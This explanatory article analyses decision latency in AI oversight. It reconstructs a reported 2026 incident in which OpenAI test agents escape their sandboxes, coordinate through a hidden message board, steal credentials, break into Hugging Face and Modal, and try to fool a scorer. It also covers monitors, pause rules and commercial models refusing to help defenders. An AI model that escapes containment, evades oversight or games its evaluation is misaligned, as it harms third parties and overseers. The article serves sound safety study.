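# Institutional decision latency as a limit on AI oversight

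## What decision latency is and how to tell it from missing information

Decision latency is the time between when anyone in an organisation first has a warning signal and when an effective stop or other remedy is in place. The idea has entered discussions of artificial intelligence because companies now run AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long chains of actions on real computer systems, often with nobody approving each step. An agent can delete files or log in to another company's server within seconds, while the people responsible for it work in shifts and coordinate through meetings and message threads.

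The term "decision latency" was already in use in software project management. Jim Johnson, chair of the Standish Group, a research firm that studies such projects, defines it in TechTarget's *Finding the root cause of ERP implementation failures* as the time between someone raising an issue and someone making the decision. Johnson considers deciding quickly more important than deciding well, because a team can reverse its mistakes. That may hold for installing business software, but it doesn't hold where damage is permanent. For AI oversight, the definition therefore has to include the time after the decision until the stop has taken effect.

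A common argument in AI governance is that agents act faster than organisations can escalate and approve, and so escape oversight even when somebody has seen the problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a legal version of this argument, warning that oversight is hard to make effective at superhuman speed and scale, and that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work on agents. The rival explanation is that overseers fail because they lack the facts, either because nobody saw the signal or because whoever saw it did not understand it. The two explanations call for different remedies. A slow organisation needs fewer approvals and more people with the right to act, while an uninformed one needs better logs and analysis, because faster decisions without new information would lead to the same mistakes sooner.

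### Five steps against one deadline

Between a signal and a stop lie five steps: detect, interpret, pass on, decide, carry out. Passing a warning to someone with more authority or a wider view is escalation. It ends, if it goes well, with a person or team who holds stop authority, the recognised right to halt a system without asking further permission. The response comes in time only if

detect + interpret + pass on + decide + carry out < time to harm

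where time to harm runs from the first detectable signal to damage that nobody can undo. Decision latency covers the last four terms, since it begins only once someone holds the signal. A monitor that takes an hour to notice an intrusion uses up the deadline without adding a minute of decision latency.

In a hypothetical case, a company's AI agent is moving customer records to new storage and starts deleting originals before it has finished copying them. The company's backups overwrite themselves 90 minutes after the first deletion, so the time to harm is 90 minutes.

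| Step | What happens | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A monitor alerts the engineer on duty | 5 | 5 |
| Interpret | The engineer establishes that nobody planned the deletions | 20 | 25 |
| Pass on | The engineer reaches the head of operations, who has stop authority | 35 | 60 |
| Decide | The head of operations consults two colleagues and orders a halt | 40 | 100 |
| Carry out | Staff revoke the agent's access and its running jobs end | 10 | 110 |

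The company was 20 minutes late, and its decision latency was 105 minutes. Instant detection would have saved five minutes, and the records would still have been lost. If the duty engineer had been authorized to order a stop and had taken ten minutes to decide, the whole response would have taken 45 minutes, half the time available.

Real incidents are rarely broken down in this much detail. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that governments ask AI companies for three lags: from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to remedy. Their example is an incident disclosed by OpenAI. Its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Nearly nine-tenths of the total time came after human review began.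 Those 150 minutes could have been spent working out what the agent was doing, finding someone to approve a halt, or carrying out the shutdown. Counting five steps instead of three separates these delays, which each need a different fix.

### Two tests for the cause

After a harm has occurred, two counterfactual questions help to distinguish decision latency from missing information. Would the harm have been prevented if the decision-maker had decided instantly on the facts they had? Would it have been prevented if they had known all the facts but the organisation had moved no faster?

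In the invented case, the head of operations knew at minute 60 that the agent was deleting records nobody had meant to delete. An immediate order to halt the agent would have taken effect at minute 70 and saved the records. With complete information but the same decision speed, the halt would still have come at minute 110, so latency, rather than missing information, caused the loss.

Suppose instead that the alert mentions only heavy storage traffic, the engineer takes it for routine copying, and at minute 60 the head of operations agrees at once that the agent may carry on. The decision has no delay left to remove. But if the alert had listed the deleted files, the same people moving at the same pace would have halted the agent at minute 70, so the cause is missing information. In some cases, either faster decisions or better information would have been enough. Where neither would have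 been enough alone, the organisation may have needed both, or the harm may have come faster than any stop mechanism could act.

The tests are less independent than they look, because people often take longer to decide when they lack facts. If the head of operations spent those 40 minutes trying to find out which files had gone, a better alert might have cut that to five. Holding the speed fixed would then exaggerate latency's role. Time spent establishing what happened therefore counts mainly as missing information, while time spent waiting for a colleague's consent counts as latency.

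Some cases fall between latency and missing information because one team holds a fact that never reaches the person with stop authority. Suppose the storage team notices the deletions at minute 5 and files a ticket that never reaches the head of operations. For the head of operations, this is missing information, since deciding instantly would have changed nothing. For the organisation, it is latency, since the storage team had the warning from minute 5 and the process of passing it on never finished. Both descriptions are accurate, but in practice the content of the ticket separates the two. If the ticket as written would have prompted a halt, escalation failed and the case counts as latency. If it would have meant little until someone combined it with another team's observation, the organisation lacked an interpretation, and forwarding the ticket faster would only have left the head of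 operations to work out what it meant.

In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) compared the 2026 security tests in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real systems outside their permitted scope. Raftari found that evaluation teams, infrastructure teams, corporate security and outside assessors each had different pieces of the relevant information. At OpenAI, engineers saw unauthorised traffic about two months before the company understood its wider significance. Raftari proposes a named incident commander with a shared record of evidence and the authority to pause related runs across teams. This person would shorten the time it takes to pass information on, and could also combine facts that different teams hold separately.

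A fast but wrong decision is a case of neither decision latency nor missing information. Suppose the head of operations has every relevant fact by minute 25 and concludes at minute 26 that the deletions are harmless tidying. Latency is small and the information is complete, but the records are still lost. In the first test, "an instant decision" therefore has to mean the decision the person actually made, moved earlier, and not the one that looks right in hindsight. Otherwise, every error of judgment would count as a delay.

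Unwillingness to stop is harder to spot because it often looks like delay from outside. An executive who doesn't want to lose a launch date can keep asking for more reviews. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what new fact or approval the executive was waiting for. If there was none, then with a faster process the executive would still have refused to stop, only earlier. Lack of authority differs from both, because someone wanted to stop the system but had no right to.

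*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control, the ability to stop a system at all, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. This distinction helps to tell decision latency from missing information. Any of the four conditions can fail while the other three hold, and a shortage of time is only one of the possible failures. An organisation that meets all four can still fail through bad judgment.

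### When a stop is worth its cost

Calling a decision slow or wrong presupposes some idea of the right one. A false stop halts a system that was doing no harm; call its cost C. A missed stop lets a harmful system continue; call its cost H. If the probability of real danger is p, stopping costs (1 − p) × C on average, because the company regrets the halt only when the alarm was false. Carrying on costs p × H. Stopping is cheaper when p × H exceeds (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

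p > C / (C + H)

If a false stop costs $10,000 and a missed stop costs $990,000, the threshold for halting the system is a 1 per cent chance that the alarm is real. The company should therefore halt the system even though 98 alarms in 100 may turn out to be false.

*Removable Defects* (2026) traces the rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and concludes that the threshold must move with the stakes, so a system with a fixed threshold is badly designed. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same expression for routing donated kidneys. The rule can also favour the less cautious choice. *Project Hermes* (2026), which describes a migraine warning system, uses interviews with users to set the penalty for a false alert at 5 and for a missed attack at 3. This puts the threshold at 5/8, so the device should alert only when an attack is more than 62.5 per cent likely.

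The formula assumes that a justified stop causes no loss and that it prevents the harm. If a halt causes a loss of C whether or not the danger is real, the threshold becomes C/H, which is almost the same number when H is large. If a halt comes too late to prevent most of the harm, H should include only the harm it can still prevent, so the case for stopping weakens as the minutes pass.

Waiting for better evidence can be better than either stopping now or carrying on. In another invented case, in thousands of dollars, C = 10 and H = 90, so the threshold is 10 per cent. After an alarm, the chance of real danger is 20 per cent. Stopping now costs 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, and carrying on costs 0.2 × 90 = 18. Suppose an engineer can run a half-hour check that always gives the right answer, while the system keeps going. The only risk is that a real danger does its damage in that half-hour. If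 the chance of that is 10 per cent, waiting costs 0.2 × 0.1 × 90 = 1.8 on average and is clearly right. If it is 60 per cent, waiting costs 10.8, and the company should stop first. Waiting and stopping now cost the same when the chance is about 44 per cent.

An imperfect check that catches nine in ten real dangers and wrongly condemns one in ten harmless runs lowers the break-even point to 33 per cent. A temporary pause shifts it further. If holding the system still for half an hour causes a loss of 2, pausing and running the same check causes a total loss of 4.6, which is better than letting the system run once the chance of damage during the check passes about 12 per cent. Much of the case for quick, reversible halts that cause little loss rests on this kind of calculation.

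Averages can mislead when one outcome is ruinous. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore allows an agent to act on stored information only if the expected loss is low and the probability of a large loss is also under a fixed limit. Good evidence may also take too long to collect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many tests a regulator needs if they consider an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay and start from even odds. The regulator needs 915 tests if the harmful behaviour appears once in a hundred cases, and 92,097 if it appears once in ten thousand.

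### Tripwires and two kinds of monitoring

An organisation can do this arithmetic before any alarm sounds. A tripwire is a condition, fixed in advance, that automatically triggers an alert or an action when it occurs. A pre-authorised response is an action approved in advance for defined circumstances, so that nobody needs fresh approval when they occur. A tripwire can exist without a pre-authorised response, for example when it alerts an engineer who still needs a manager's approval to act. Stock exchanges combine the two when they automatically halt trading after prices fall by a set amount.

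Pause by default is a rule that activity stops unless someone shows in time that the alarm is false. An unanswered alert therefore halts the system instead of leaving it running, as it would in ordinary escalation.

Raftari proposes two thresholds for estimated risk. Above the higher one, the control system blocks the action and ends all related runs. Between the two, it pauses them for independent review. The organisation would set both thresholds before a test begins and check them for false stops and missed events. Raftari predicts that this would shorten the time from detection to containment compared with case-by-case escalation, but has not tested this. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". Someone still has to define the trigger, measure it and verify that it has occurred, and an automated system will repeat the error of a badly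 chosen trigger at machine speed.

Monitoring can be offline or blocking. Offline monitoring reviews an AI system's actions after the system has carried them out, so it prevents lasting damage only when all five steps fit inside the time to harm. Blocking monitoring reviews an action beforehand and can prevent it, so the time to harm never begins for a harmful action that it catches. It also delays harmless actions. Blocking tends to work on one action at a time, and Pistillo and colleagues note that agents refused one route keep searching for another. A monitor can therefore correctly block a hundred attempts without anyone considering whether the run should continue.

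### Time, authority and attention

Recent writing on these questions contains far more argument than measurement. Pistillo and colleagues compile figures published by AI companies, and a paper on tired reviewers scores a small set of agent actions. Raftari reconstructs incidents from public records. The other works on oversight discussed here are theoretical or synthesise earlier research.

Rosenbacke and colleagues make the broadest case that control depends on time. In their account, control means being able to detect a problem, challenge a decision and intervene "while intervention can still alter the outcome", so authority that arrives later is only nominal. They support this with governance theory and a catalogue of fifty older mechanisms, from referees to quarantine, but they do not measure response times. Their definition makes time a necessary condition for control, but it cannot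 establish how often that condition is the one that fails.

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, blames slow intervention on the organisation's own safeguards. As regulation grows, companies add committees, compliance reviews and ethics functions, which all have a duty to oversee but seldom a clear right to act. Fear of liability and overlapping responsibilities then delay intervention, a condition Frimpong calls authority paralysis. Its visible signs would be slow escalation, layers of approval and bottlenecks during incidents. The paper is explicitly theory-building and tests none of its propositions. Its argument also has a gap, because extra layers slow a stop only if stopping needs everyone's agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. Adding stations to that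 system makes it slower to launch but quicker to halt. The effect of adding people therefore probably depends on whether they can veto continuing or stopping.

The review-overload argument concerns human attention. According to company reports collected by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform. Automated filtering and AI summaries narrow these down, and people read about 50 a week. At that pace, if one incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, reading them would take almost two years. The company could presumably go faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues concede, so the figure is better treated as evidence of little spare review capacity than as a forecast of response time.

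Sending more actions to human reviewers may even make oversight worse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) hand-labelled 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult, and weighted a missed catastrophic action fifty times as heavily as a false alarm. Under that weighting, the best policy was to refer almost everything to a person. Turan then simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for the first 25 reviews and loses two percentage points of reliability with each one after that, down to a floor of 20 per cent. Referring every action to this reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while referring 64 per cent of actions let 42 per cent through. As Turan acknowledges, this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, and nobody has yet fitted the curve to real reviewers. Still, the simulation shows an effect of false alarms that the stopping rule leaves out. High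 stakes lower the threshold, a lower threshold produces more alarms, and each false alarm makes the reviewer slightly less reliable on the next action, as well as incurring C.

An overloaded reviewer may let the queue grow, which causes latency, or clear it by approving things unread, which produces fast, wrong decisions that measuring response times won't reveal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives reasons to expect unread approvals, because people who see an AI system's decision before forming their own tend to agree with it, and mental overload pushes them towards shortcuts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, call this overload oversight saturation. They would cap the review load per person and, when the queue exceeds the cap, slow the agents down, pause the less important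 ones or bring in more reviewers. They also suggest planting known errors in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them, which is almost the only way to tell whether a fast reviewer is actually reading.

### The action envelope

If people cannot decide quickly enough during an incident, they can decide beforehand. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) develops this idea for software security, where a defender may have seconds to cut off a computer that is leaking data. An accountable person sets an "action envelope", which is a class of actions that an automated system may take without waiting for approval, with limits on how far it may go. An action qualifies if the organisation can reverse it within a tolerable time. A typical example is blocking a suspicious network address for an hour, with automatic expiry. People audit a sample of these actions afterwards. The system needs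 approval for any action outside the envelope, even an urgent one.

Ghanem's criterion for when this is needed is the time available for a decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the ratio is below one, people cannot meaningfully approve each action individually. Ghanem also recommends that organisations run halt drills and record how long a stop takes, which would provide a measured time for the "carry out" row of the table above. The framework is conceptual, and Ghanem reports no experiment.

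Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reach a similar position from law. They describe machine-readable legal instruments that permit, refuse or escalate each act before an agent performs it, and compare the drafter to an investor who sets buying and selling prices in advance. They acknowledge that the drafter may leave something out. For example, an agent could obey a spending limit and a list of approved customers while misleading those customers about prices. They propose escalating doubtful acts to a person, with a cap on the rate of escalation, so cases the drafter failed to foresee again depend on the reviewer's limited attention.

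Halting an AI test run fits easily inside an envelope of this kind, since staff can restart it the next day and lose only some computing time. But the effects of halting a system while patients or pilots are relying on it may be irreversible.

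## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion: eight weeks of warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. They began shutting down the tests on 19 July, eight days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems.

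OpenAI published the fullest account of those eight weeks on 26 August, in a technical report with a table of events timed to the minute in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), seven hours ahead of San Francisco. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response process, so nearly all the evidence about who at the company knew what comes from OpenAI itself.

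In ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the incident, an agent is given a program with a specified flaw and must build a working attack on it. OpenAI ran the test with its usual safeguards switched off to measure the most a model could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to have internet access or contact with other agents. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server, which ran a product called Artifactory and could fetch packages from the internet. The agents used this server to escape their isolation.

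Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

### Messages between agents in late May

The behaviour began in training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note on the package server asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server, partly from information on the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload used login tokens that Hugging Face users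 had exposed online to create files on Hugging Face. Agents were therefore using strangers' accounts more than six weeks before the July intrusion, though OpenAI has found no link between the two episodes.

OpenAI reports that around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of internet access that the rules forbade. OpenAI does not name the team or say how it interpreted what it saw, or whether anyone proposed stopping a run. Forty days later, when OpenAI opened a security incident after the server failed, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still did not know about the message board.

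During those weeks, OpenAI was also training a research model, never intended for release, that later led the intrusion. The message board and the unintended internet access were open while the model trained. OpenAI later reviewed the records of one training run that contributed to the model and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around restrictions, and that training sometimes rewarded them for doing so. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also rose over the run. A halt in May would have cut off the access and might also have kept the model from learning to look for it.

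### The port-sweep alert of 27 June

On Saturday 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep inside its research network. A port sweep is an automated check for open connections, and intruders often start with one. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

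Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. "Failed to act on" fits better here, because the responders had found the source and understood much of what it was doing. The alert, the diagnosis and the advice all seem to have come on the same day, so the decision probably took hours at most, though OpenAI gives no clock times.

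OpenAI has not published the reasoning behind the advice. Tracing the sweep to a hacking test may have made it look like expected behaviour, since agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack the program in their own task. But moving through OpenAI's network was not part of the test.

The responders also seem not to have known that agents had obtained administrator rights on the package server at 20:15 the previous evening. The agents went on to create accounts for themselves. According to OpenAI, responders found evidence of this only in July. On 29 June, two days after the advice to carry on, the agents were running their own commands on the server.

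The rule that weighs false stops against missed ones shows how much the advice assumed. If a missed stop does only twenty times as much harm as a false one, halting is justified once the probability that a stop is needed exceeds a threshold just under 5 per cent. The responders knew the alarm was real, because they had confirmed that the agents were using the server to move through the network. They were still uncertain how much harm this could do, and they must have thought it very little. After the incident, OpenAI planned to make certain behaviours grounds for escalation in themselves, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. If such a list had been in force on 27 June, the on-call staff would not have needed to estimate the harm before escalating.

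### The outage and the restart

The agents used the package server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July, a Saturday and a public holiday in the United States. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50, according to the incident table. This time they found the unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took the server offline that day and had a replacement running by 01:16 on 6 July, five hours and 26 minutes after the incident opened. They also removed the shared credential that the agents had exploited, blocked the vulnerable route and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it paused some evaluations in the meantime.

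OpenAI responded quickly once the incident was open. But these measures addressed a vulnerable server, and the larger problem was a population of agents that shared what they learned and kept looking for ways out. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, although on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier and the internal team had seen it in May. The split in knowledge that Raftari described seems to have existed even within OpenAI's incident response. The rebuild then wiped the message board as a side effect, although OpenAI kept the old server's storage.

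On 7 July, OpenAI approved a restart. Its researchers launched several large ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents in total, many of which ran for days. The earliest of the agents that Wijk and colleagues traced started at about 21:00, and agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. The repair had lasted less than 47 hours, and the evaluations were not running for much of that time.

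### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

Agents had set up a new message board by the evening of 8 July. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. By then, about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

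Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any ExploitGym task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not earned. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents declined to take part and, in their reasoning, described the activity as unethical.

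On 9 July, agents took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and later used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, agents extracted confidential data, including credentials, from a Hugging Face production server. The share of active agents in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. At 16:07, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By OpenAI's count, they eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

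At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, because so many stopped together and none had discussed running out of budget. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this drop in activity, the sharpest of the attack, was presumably an accident and not the result of a decision to intervene. The remaining agents went on to collect more credentials and copy source code.

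These numbers are somewhat uncertain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and studied about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, found errors in the agents' work, and had to reconstruct most of the timestamps. OpenAI set the period covered, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information. However, the investigators took no payment, and they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they note.

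### How Hugging Face detected and contained the attack

Hugging Face did not know about OpenAI's tests and had to work from traces on its own servers. The company explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it uses language models to separate real signals from noise in its security records. It detected the intrusion by correlating several of these signals. Staff then closed the flaws that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.

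The disclosure does not give the hour of the first alert, so Hugging Face's own decision latency cannot be calculated from it. Hugging Face's later forensic account, as summarised in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, traces 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and puts the time inside Hugging Face at about two and a half days. Defenders responded during that time by closing some access paths, but the agents rebuilt their access by another path each time. Defenders did not effectively stop them until 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents and asked Modal to remove them from the customer's application there.

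Most of the intrusion happened over a weekend. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". The change suggests that its weekend coverage had been inadequate for an attack that could spread across several clusters in half a day, though the company does not say that an alert went unanswered that weekend.

Refusals by commercial AI models also hampered the defenders. Hugging Face first sent the attack log to leading commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, and ran it on its own machines. It worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days.

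Hugging Face describes the refusals as an obstacle to reconstructing the attack. They must have taken up some time, but the company does not say that they delayed containment. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun its reconstruction with open models before the two companies' teams made contact. The same refusals could matter more in a faster-moving attack, because a defender who does not know which credentials the attacker holds cannot be sure of having revoked them all.

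### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it. OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the event (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

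Agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, just after five in the morning in San Francisco, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. OpenAI's responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. Before then, the agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, by 14:43. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the machines underneath their test environment, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account on the package server. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning.

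OpenAI connected the two incidents almost by chance. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same breach. OpenAI announced its role the following day.

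Stopping the agents also took longer than deciding to stop them. OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs on 20 July and reported that the family of research models was shut down by 23 July. It ended all training and use of the model itself on 25 July, then found and shut down one more running version on 29 July. Its remedies include a company-wide tool for finding and halting evaluations by type, which suggests that responders in July had no quick way to do this.

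### How much of the failure was latency

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access through the package server, around the time of the internal team's sighting (26 May, 18:24) | First disclosure of Hugging Face secrets (11 July, 04:38) | 45 days |
| On-call staff advise against a stop (27 June) | First disclosure of Hugging Face secrets | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI opens a security incident (5 July, 19:50) | Replacement server running (6 July, 01:16) | 5 h 26 min |
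| Replacement server running | Agents back on the internet (8 July, 00:06) | 46 h 50 min |
| First disclosure of Hugging Face secrets | Monitoring alert at OpenAI (19 July, 12:03) | 8 days 7 h |
| Monitoring alert at OpenAI | Responders begin stopping runs (19 July, 17:37) | 5 h 34 min |

Counted from the May sighting, OpenAI's decision latency was about 54 days, from around 26 May to 19 July. This figure makes OpenAI look slower to decide than it was, because no decision was pending for most of those days. As far as the public record shows, nobody had asked for a stop by the middle of June.

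Latency was clearly not the problem with the decision of 27 June. If the on-call staff had reached the same conclusion as soon as the alert arrived, the run would only have continued a few hours sooner. They misjudged the danger, perhaps because they did not know that the agents already had administrator rights. Even halting the run that day might not have protected Hugging Face, since the intrusion came from experiments that OpenAI launched ten days later. To prevent it, the halt would have had to lead someone to ask why isolated agents were talking to each other, and to keep the evaluations off until there was an answer.

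The May sighting is more likely to be a case of decision latency. One part of OpenAI had a warning that never reached the people who handled the July incident, although OpenAI had more than six weeks to pass it on. Whether they would have halted the run because of it depends on what the internal team could have written. The June responders knew about the message board and the movement through the network and still let the run continue, so a bare description of the same behaviour might well have led to the same decision in May.

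The May sighting could have made the most difference at the restart of 7 July. By then the leaders had shown that they would take a shared server offline within hours of finding a takeover. They approved new runs after repairing the flaws they knew about. If they had also known that agents had been exchanging methods for weeks and had reached the internet before, they would have had good reason to expect another way out. With the facts they had on 7 July, they would have approved the restart even if they had decided instantly, so their problem was missing information. OpenAI as a whole failed to escalate the sighting and also to interpret it, since the company concedes that nobody had yet understood what the messages implied.

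Another gap was in detection. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a task. These covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations involved. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and some noted that it was probably unauthorised. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

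That estimate should be treated with some caution because it describes the system in late August, after OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour. An alert is also only the start of a response, as the events of 27 June showed. Still, if responders had moved as quickly as they did on 19 July, when they began stopping runs within six hours, a day's notice would have protected Hugging Face. It might not have protected the Modal customer, whose application the agents had entered about 44 hours before the Hugging Face breach.

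The clearest evidence for latency comes from 19 July. OpenAI had an alert while the agents were still active, and stopping them within two and a half hours would probably have kept them from reading the 956 secrets. OpenAI has not said how it spent the five and a half hours. It may have been working out what the alert meant, reaching people early on a Sunday or finding the runs to stop, and only some of that would count as waiting for a decision. The delay made no difference to Hugging Face, which had locked the agents out six days earlier.

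The agents' speed therefore explains less than it first appears to, because OpenAI had weeks before the intrusion in which an ordinary, unhurried process could have kept these evaluations from restarting. Once the intrusion began, the agents did move too fast for an organisation that needs meetings to act. They went from their first command on a Hugging Face server to control over several clusters in half a day, and the events of 19 July show what agents can do while people investigate. Understanding the incident fully was hard. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts, specialist help and around $400,000 worth of computing, and still substantially revised their account between visits. The June responders could not have pieced all of it together from a port sweep, but they did not need a full understanding to pause a test.

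### OpenAI's defence and the question of pressure

OpenAI accepts part of this criticism in its post of 26 August, which says that "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" contributed to the incident. It promises clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. The promise about stopping and restarting runs suggests that it was unclear who had this authority in June, when the on-call staff "advised" on stopping and the record does not show whose decision it was. But there is no sign that anyone tried to stop a run and lacked the authority to do so.

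The company's defence is hindsight. It wrote in the technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which admits a mistake rather than just a missed opportunity. Hindsight is a reasonable defence for May, when an agent leaving notes on a server may have looked like a curiosity, although the forbidden internet access is harder to excuse. The defence is weak for 27 June, because by then the responders knew that agents had left the bounds of their test and were moving through the network, which a sandbox is meant to prevent.

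A less forgiving explanation is that people at OpenAI saw enough to worry them but did not want to hold up the work. OpenAI uses cybersecurity evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so halting them can delay a product. Staff under pressure to release might accept a reassuring diagnosis in June and restart the tests in July as soon as the server worked again. OpenAI said the controls it imposed after the incident came "at the cost of research velocity", which is some evidence that safety and speed competed.

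Staff testimony would be the best evidence of whether release pressure was a cause. OpenAI's technical report includes none about deadlines, and the nine researchers Wijk and colleagues spoke with in depth were helping them understand the agents and the data. OpenAI also had reason to choose its words carefully, because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that same week, according to Axios. Release pressure is therefore a possible cause, but nobody has established it from these records.

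Some of the known facts count against it. The model that led the intrusion was a research prototype, so there was no release to delay. On 5 July, OpenAI took offline a server that many research workloads shared, and after 20 July it paused part of its training on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI was therefore willing to stop some work, but in each case the evidence of a serious compromise was already plain. Pressure is more likely to have an effect when the evidence is ambiguous, because it can then determine who has to prove their case. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Had the burden been reversed, as it now is at OpenAI for the most severe alerts, the on-call staff would have had to show that agents roaming the company's network were harmless.

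## OpenAI's thirty-minute pause rule

On 18 August 2026, four weeks after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a new system for responding to alarms about its own models. For the most severe alerts, the people on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever the model was doing.

### From a model's activity to a pause

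OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes monitoring in several stages. Small detectors called activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of its actions. The investigators check for behaviour such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.

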